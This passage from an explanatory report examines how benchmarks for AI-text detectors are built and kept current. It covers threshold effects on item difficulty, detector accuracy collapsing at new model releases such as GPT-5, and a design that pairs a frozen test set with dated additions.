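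In its simplest form, the probability that a detector with ability $\theta$ labels a text correctly is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The text's difficulty, $b$, is the ability at which a detector has an even chance of being right. Its discrimination, $a$, determines how quickly the chance of being right rises with ability. Take a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and two detectors with abilities of 0 and 1. If the text's discrimination is 2, the detectors' chances of being right are 27% and 73%, so the text separates them well. If its discrimination is 0.2, the chances are 47.5% and 52.5%, so the text barely separates them.

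Zhao and colleagues ran 14 detectors, 11 zero-shot and three trained, on their 32,000 texts. They used a five-dimensional version of the model to allow for detectors being good at different things. Each text has five values for difficulty and five for discrimination, all estimated from only 14 right-or-wrong results. The estimates for any single text therefore depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

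The method can also be used to shorten a benchmark. The researchers sorted the texts into 12 clusters by their estimated difficulty and discrimination, and kept the 174 texts closest to each cluster's centre. This gave a subset of 2,088 texts, 6.5% of the total. The 14 detectors' accuracies followed a similar pattern on the subset and on the full benchmark, although several were higher on the subset. If this also held for new detectors, testing them on the subset would save a lot of computing.

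Zhao and colleagues don't test this, because they checked the subset on the same 14 detectors whose results they had used to choose the texts. They acknowledge that new detectors might behave differently. They also don't compare the subset with a random one. With 2,088 random texts, the 95% interval for an accuracy of 60% extends about two percentage points either side, while the detectors' accuracies ranged from 50.5% to 65.6%. A random subset would therefore also preserve most of the large differences between detectors.

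Human texts also make up 60% of the subset, compared with 50% of the full benchmark. This alone raises the accuracy of detectors that rarely flag anything. Choosing texts near cluster centres probably leaves out unusual human texts, which matter most for measuring a low FPR.

### How the thresholds affect difficulty

A more basic problem is that whether a detector counts as correct depends on its threshold, which Zhao and colleagues set by maximising TPR minus FPR on the test texts. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* calls the result of such tuning an "oracle ceiling".

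The follow-up by Li and colleagues, from the same group, tested the same detectors on the same 32,000 texts in November. This time they used five-fold cross-validation, which fits everything trainable on four fifths of the texts and tests it on the rest. The F1 scores changed dramatically:

| Detector | ROC AUC, October | F1, October | F1, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.742 | 0.626 | 0.623 |
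| LogRank | 0.621 | 0.703 | 0.510 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.600 | 0.686 | 0.422 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.421 | 0.665 | 0.079 |

DetectGPT went from last of the 14 to first, although its F1 hardly changed. Neither paper explains why, but different thresholds are the likely cause, because Fast-DetectGPT's ROC AUC was 0.600 in both October and November. If Fast-DetectGPT's October F1 and accuracy come from the same threshold, it flagged about 86% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones that month, compared with 30% and 13% in November. Flagging every text as AI would give an F1 of 0.667, higher than DetectGPT's in either month.

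The choice of threshold affects the estimates of difficulty. With the October threshold, Fast-DetectGPT got most human texts wrong, so they would count as difficult for it. With the November threshold, it got most AI texts wrong instead, even though it ranked the texts equally well. The threshold also affects the estimates of ability. DetectGPT had the highest ROC AUC of the 14 detectors but the lowest value on the dimension that the October study treats as general ability.

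DetectGPT's October figures are also inconsistent with each other. On balanced data, an accuracy of 0.625 means TPR minus FPR is 0.25. If no threshold gives a larger gap, the ROC curve is never more than 0.25 above the diagonal, and the area under it can't exceed 1 − 0.75²/2, or about 0.72. The reported ROC AUC is 0.742, so either at least one figure is wrong or the threshold wasn't the best one.

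Li and colleagues also tested whether the October estimates help with other texts. Their detector, FIBER, combines Fast-DetectGPT's score with the other detectors' labels and the estimated properties of past texts. On the original benchmark, it raised the ROC AUC from 0.600 to 0.664. On an older collection with text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, FIBER scored 0.889, lower than Fast-DetectGPT alone at 0.922. The combination as a whole didn't transfer, but this result doesn't show whether the difficulty estimates were the cause.

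To test a shortened benchmark better, its builder would set thresholds on separate human texts, choose the subset using ten of the detectors, and hold out the other four. The builder would then compare the held-out detectors' ROC AUCs and ranking on the subset with those on the full benchmark. Repeating this for different groups of four, and for many random subsets with the same size and mix of texts, would show whether the selection method does better than chance. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to shorten a benchmark by randomly sampling source texts from each domain and keeping all their AI versions.

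## Updating the benchmark as language models change

Suppose a builder tests a detector in January and finds a TPR of 90%, then repeats the test in December and finds 84%. The drop could come from changes in the generators, the detector version, the way people write, or the builder's own prompts or sampling settings. The builder can't tell which from the two scores alone.

### Separating the causes

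To tell a new generator from a new detector version, the builder needs the January texts and access to the January detector. In this invented example, the source texts, prompts and settings are the same on both dates, and each detector version has a threshold that gives an FPR of 1% on the same human texts. The table shows TPRs:

| | January's AI texts | December's AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| January's detector version | 90% | 70% |
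| December's detector version | 93% | 84% |

The old detector scores 20 points lower on the new texts than on January's, so the new generators are harder for it to detect. The updated version scores 14 points higher than the old one on those new texts, which reduces the overall drop to 6 points. A school that never updated its detector would have had the full 20-point drop. The update gained only 3 points on January's texts, which suggests that it mainly improved detection of text from newer models.

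After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Ren and colleagues used it to rewrite scientific abstracts, and Pangram labelled only 34.0% of the results as AI or AI-assisted. Pangram was nearly perfect on older models, so the new model was probably the cause of the low detection rate. Detection improved considerably after Pangram released version 3.3.2 in May.

This kind of comparison is possible only while the old version still runs, and Pangram has since retired version 3.3.2. Before a version is retired, the builder should run it on the newest texts and save its score for every text. Otherwise, the top right cell of the table can never be filled.

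Changes in human writing affect the false positive rate. At a fixed threshold, new human texts can't affect the true positive rate, so the builder can measure the effect of these changes by running the same detector version on old and new human texts and comparing the false positive rates. Resetting the threshold on the new texts, or reporting only ROC AUC, would mix this effect with the effect of changes in the generators.

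Prompts can affect detection as much as generators do. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, the researchers Kazuki Nakajima and Takayuki Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite about 500 abstracts with three different prompts, and trained a separate detector for each version and prompt. The median TPR at an FPR of 1% was 97.3% when the prompt had the model condense the abstract into bullet points and then expand them, 88.1% when it asked for academic language, and 75.9% when it asked for more clarity and coherence. A builder who switched from the first prompt to the third while adding newer models could mistake that 21-point drop for the effect of the models. Running the new prompt on an old generator as well would prevent this mistake.

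Sampling settings can't always stay the same from one model to the next. The GPT-5 models in this study accepted only the default temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. A benchmark builder who had used greedy decoding with GPT-4 couldn't do the same with GPT-5. To compare the two fairly, the builder would have to regenerate the GPT-4 texts at the default temperature.

### Twenty-three versions in three years

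Nakajima and Mizuno's main experiment, published in October 2026, used 4,000 abstracts from 2009–2018 issues of the journal PNAS, 1,000 from each of four fields. Fourteen models from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba rewrote them with the bullet-point prompt. The models date from June 2023 to August 2026. The detectors were RoBERTa classifiers, each trained on 3,164 abstracts plus one rewrite per abstract, and tested on 791 others. Their thresholds were set to give an FPR of 1% on abstracts that no model had rewritten.

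Detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on had a median TPR of 99.9%. A more realistic test used detectors trained only on the vendor's earlier versions, because journals usually receive a new model's text before anyone has trained a detector on it. For 18 of the 20 later versions, these detectors caught at least 85.5% of the rewrites, but they caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026. Muse-Glimmer belongs to a different model family from Meta's earlier Llama models, so its result is closer to a leave-one-family-out test than to a test of an ordinary update.

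Accuracy fell suddenly at two releases instead of declining steadily. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward, while one trained only on Qwen2.5 caught 86% of those by Qwen3.8, which came out almost two years later. Training on other vendors' models didn't help detect GPT-5's rewrites. A detector trained on all 11 earlier versions in the study caught 26.7% of them.

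The two collapses also occurred with the other prompts and with a simple word-frequency detector. They were less severe at an FPR of 5%, where the RoBERTa detectors detected 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's. A benchmark that reported only results at the stricter FPR would make the GPT-5 detector look less useful than it was.

Nakajima and Mizuno then compared the models' vocabularies. If $P$ and $Q$ are the word frequencies of two versions' rewrites, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

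$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical word frequencies and 1 for texts with no words in common. If one model uses two words equally often and another uses them 90% and 10% of the time, it is 0.15.

Detectors transferred worse between versions that diverged more (rank correlation −0.85). Controlling for the time between releases barely changed the correlation (−0.79). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their nearest predecessor's. A benchmark builder could compare a new model's vocabulary with older ones before paying for a full set of texts. The study included only two collapses, too few to show how large a divergence should cause concern.

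### Errors that an update can add

When a vendor updates a detector for new models, its false positive rate (FPR) can rise. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated a journal that runs all 23 version-specific detectors and flags an abstract if any of them does. Although each detector had an FPR of about 1%, together they flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 21%.

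Training one detector on a mixture of all 23 versions kept the FPR at 0.8%, but that detector missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though it had trained on some of them. Giving the combined 23 detectors a single stricter threshold worked better. Their FPR fell to 1.1%, the median TPR was 99.3%, and they missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Benchmark maintainers need to retest a detector on human texts and old generators after every update, because testing it only on the newest model would not reveal these side effects.

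The study also tested Pangram 3.3.2 on 400 rewrites by each model. The detector missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. GPT-5 came out nine months before this version of Pangram, but Muse-Glimmer came out three months after it, so the detector can't have been trained on Muse-Glimmer's text. The results cover only one journal and one kind of writing, and they don't include rewrites by Claude or Gemini.

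### EvoBench

Smaller updates can also change a detector's results. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoBench*, tested 14 detectors on 29 versions from seven model families. The benchmark has 750 human texts, 150 each from news, stories, biomedical answers, social media and academic writing. Every version produced one AI text for each, by continuing an opening, answering a question or rephrasing a post. These are average ROC AUCs for two detectors on an early and a late version of each model:

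| Model | Early and late version | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023, April 2024 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.83, 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024, November 2024 | 0.80, 0.73 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet | February 2024, October 2024 | 0.85, 0.76 | 0.80, 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku | March 2024, October 2024 | 0.91, 0.65 | 0.84, 0.82 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.5, 2.5 | 0.80, 0.83 | 0.71, 0.73 |
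| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 3.1, 3.3 | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.80, 0.81 |

With 750 texts in each class, a difference below about 0.03 could be due to chance. The clear changes are all declines, and all involve GPT or Claude. Some were abrupt. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.86 on the June 2024 version of Claude Sonnet, slightly higher than on the February version, then dropped to 0.76 on the October version. The same update could also move the two detectors' scores in opposite directions. On academic writing by the newer Claude Haiku, Fast-DetectGPT's score fell from 0.94 to 0.46, while RADAR's rose from 0.67 to 0.82.

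EvoBench summarises such changes in a score called EMG. If $\mu$ is the average change in ROC AUC from a family's base version to the others, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those changes, then

$$\text{EMG}=100\times\frac{\mu}{\sigma+1}$$

Since $\sigma$ is usually far below 1, EMG is close to the average change in hundredths. For Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-4o, $\mu$ is −0.0366 and $\sigma$ is 0.027, so EMG is −3.56. A detector that guessed at random on every version would get a better score, about 0, so EMG can't be interpreted without the ROC AUCs.

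The choice of versions also matters. Fast-DetectGPT's EMG for Claude Haiku, −13.16, matches the average of two changes: a drop of 0.256 on the newer Haiku and a drop of 0.036 on Claude 3 Opus. But Opus is a larger model, and its version date is a week earlier than the first Haiku's, so the second drop does not measure the effect of updates over time.

Yu and colleagues recommend training a detector on text from the first version of each model family so that it needs retraining less often. Adding text from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to one detector's training data raised its ROC AUC on the November 2023 version from 0.81 to 0.86. For GPT-4o, the same strategy raised ROC AUC by only about 0.01. The approach can fail, as it did in the turnover study, where a detector trained on that same first version of GPT-4 missed almost all text from GPT-5 and later models.

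### Binoculars on newer models

A master's thesis at the University of Waterloo tested larger steps between generations. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, had four OpenAI and four Anthropic models write new texts from titles, summaries and story prompts, then ran Binoculars on them. These are its TPRs at an FPR of 1%:

| Generator | Release | Academic | News | Creative |
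|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 62% | 41% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 1% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0% | 9% | 27% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0% | 11% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 49% | not tested | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 11% | not tested | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5% | not tested | 62% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 6% | not tested | 81% |

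Binoculars did much worse on academic text by the newer models. Its ROC AUC on academic text by GPT-4.1 was still 0.93, so it ranked most texts correctly, but it would have been useless to a school with a strict limit on false positives. Some of the true positive rates are uncertain because the GPT-4.1 data had at most about 330 human texts per domain, and three or fewer of them determined the threshold.

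The decline wasn't steady either. Binoculars detected more of Claude 4 Sonnet's stories than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. David suggests that newer models write more like people, and that GPT-3.5 may be easy to detect because it resembles the older Falcon models that Binoculars uses for scoring. If the second explanation is right, part of the decline is due to the age of the detector's models.

RoBERTa detectors trained on each generator's own text caught at least 95% of it in every domain. David also tested these detectors on other models from the same company. This table gives the results between the oldest and newest models, with the TPR of a detector trained on the test model for comparison:

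| Trained on | Tested on | TPR | TPR when trained on the test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | o4-mini | 22% | 98% |
| o4-mini | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 97% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 4 Sonnet | 58% | 96% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 85% |

The thesis concludes that detectors trained on new models generally transfer better to old ones than the reverse. Its OpenAI results fit this conclusion. The detector trained on GPT-3.5 lost 76 points on o4-mini, while the one trained on o4-mini lost 41 on GPT-3.5. A shortage of training text doesn't explain the difference, because the GPT-3.5 detector had about five times as much. For Anthropic, the detector trained on the old model had the higher raw TPR when tested on the other model, and the losses were almost equal, at 38 and 37 points. Two companies are too few to establish a general rule.

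### Why a release date doesn't measure difficulty

These results are not enough to conclude that AI text becomes harder to detect every year, because *LLMTrace* found the opposite trend. One of its detectors marks the parts of a text that a model wrote, and its F1 rose by 0.11 for each year that the generators were newer. *LLMTrace* attributes this rise to an artefact of its data, because the oldest generators in the test were also the smallest open models, which were under-represented in the dataset. The detector's F1 was between 0.29 and 0.50 on small models such as the first Llama, and between 0.83 and 0.90 on leading commercial ones.

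When newer models seem harder to detect, the trend needs the same scrutiny, because release date is related to model size, training methods and, most importantly, which models' text the detector was trained on. In the turnover study, Pangram's miss rate did not correlate significantly with release date (correlation 0.25, p = 0.25). Binoculars caught 0.1% of the rewrites by GPT-4 (2023), 30.3% of those by Llama 4 Maverick (2025) and none of those by GPT-5 (later in 2025).

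Detectors often miss text from models of another period, whether those models are newer or older than the ones used in training. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three newest models in the study caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so anyone who started with those detectors would think that GPT-4 was the difficult model. Among 104 pairs of versions from the same vendor, the detector trained on the older version caught fewer than half of the newer version's rewrites in 47 pairs, and the detector trained on the newer version caught fewer than half of the older version's in 41.

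A benchmark needs separate tests for whether a new model's text differs from earlier models' text and whether it is difficult to detect, as GPT-5 shows. When the prompt asked for clarity and coherence, a detector trained on earlier OpenAI models caught 7.9% of GPT-5's rewrites, while one trained on GPT-5's own text caught 95.1%. The median for detectors trained and tested on the same model's text was 75.9%, so GPT-5's rewrites were easier than most to recognise once a detector had seen examples.

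A benchmark builder can test whether text from newer models is harder to detect by training a detector on the same number of texts from each version, keeping the prompts and source texts fixed, and comparing models of similar size. If the TPR still fell with release date across several families, newer text would be harder for that kind of detector, though another kind might still detect it easily.

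### How far the benchmarks lag

Some tests include models from 2026. Nine of the 23 versions in the turnover study came out that year, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.8, and Ren and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as soon as it appeared. But by December 2026, the newest model in the turnover study was four months old.

Standard benchmarks lag much further behind. *WaveDetect* (2026), a detector paper from June, used EvoBench to test how well its method works as models change, but the newest dated model version in that test was from November 2024, 19 months earlier. *SPADE* (2026), from November, still listed RAID among its datasets, more than three years after the release of RAID's newest open generator. A good result on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a detector works on text from the models that students and authors currently use.

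### A frozen set and dated additions

A benchmark can serve both purposes if it combines a frozen set, whose texts, labels and prompts never change, with a series of dated additions made using current models. A university might freeze 2,400 human essays with their AI versions, and every three months have the newest models revise 300 of the same essays with the same prompts. With one text per essay, a TPR near 90% would have a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, small enough to reveal a large drop like the one at GPT-5.

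Each addition should again include at least one older generator. If the detector's TPR on that generator also falls, something other than the new models is affecting the results, such as a change in settings or an error in the builder's software. The university should also renew its small set of verified recent essays each year.

The builder has to record the exact model behind every text. EvoBench includes a model called "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that OpenAI could attach to a different model at any time, so nobody can be sure of generating comparable texts again. Nakajima and Mizuno used version-specific names for commercial models and recorded the exact revision of the weights for open ones. The record for each text also needs the source text, the prompt, the sampling settings and the date of the request. For every detector run on the text, it needs the detector's version, the date of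 the run, the score and the threshold.

The builder should remove an old generator from the main score when it no longer matters to the score's readers. A school could retire a model a year after students lose access to it. A journal that screens its archive should keep the same model for longer, because texts written with it remain in the archive. Texts from retired models stay in the frozen set so that the builder can check whether detector updates have weakened performance on them.

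Retiring a generator from the benchmark can make a detector seem to improve when it hasn't changed. If a detector's TPRs on four generators are 60%, 90%, 95% and 95%, the average is 85%, and dropping the first generator raises it to 93%. The builder should write the retirement rule before seeing the results, and recalculate earlier averages without the retired generator.

Published scores also need an expiry date. Six months is a reasonable maximum, but a single model release can make a score obsolete much sooner. Nakajima and Mizuno argue that the need for retesting should depend on which models have appeared rather than how much time has passed. A builder can keep the six-month limit and also check each major new model by having it revise 200 source texts, then running the detector on them at its existing threshold. If the published TPR was 90%, a result below 85% is unlikely to be due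 to chance, and the old score should expire immediately. This check costs little because it needs no new human texts. The score should also expire when a new version of the detector is released, since the FPR may have changed.

### Comparability or relevance

*On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) warns that constant model updates may mean the field never has a gold-standard benchmark. A frozen test set can't serve as one because its generators become outdated and developers can tune their detectors to it. Changing the set every quarter doesn't solve the problem, since a detector's true positive rate could rise from 88% in March to 91% in June just because the June texts were easier.

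Two detectors tested in different quarters can be compared fairly only by running both on the same texts. A fixed correction, such as adding 5 points to every June score if the June texts are harder, doesn't work because the difference in difficulty depends on the detector. In the example of January and December, one detector version scored 20 points lower on the newer texts and the other scored 9 points lower, so any single correction would be wrong for at least one of them.

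The builder should rerun every available detector on each new addition to the benchmark and rank detectors only within one addition. Someone choosing a detector now should use the ranking from the latest addition, even though that addition has fewer texts and a shorter history. The frozen set is better for checking whether a particular product has improved since last year. If a vendor's scores rise on the frozen set but stay flat on successive additions, the vendor may have tuned its detector to the public texts, and the builder should replace them with a new frozen set that developers haven't seen.
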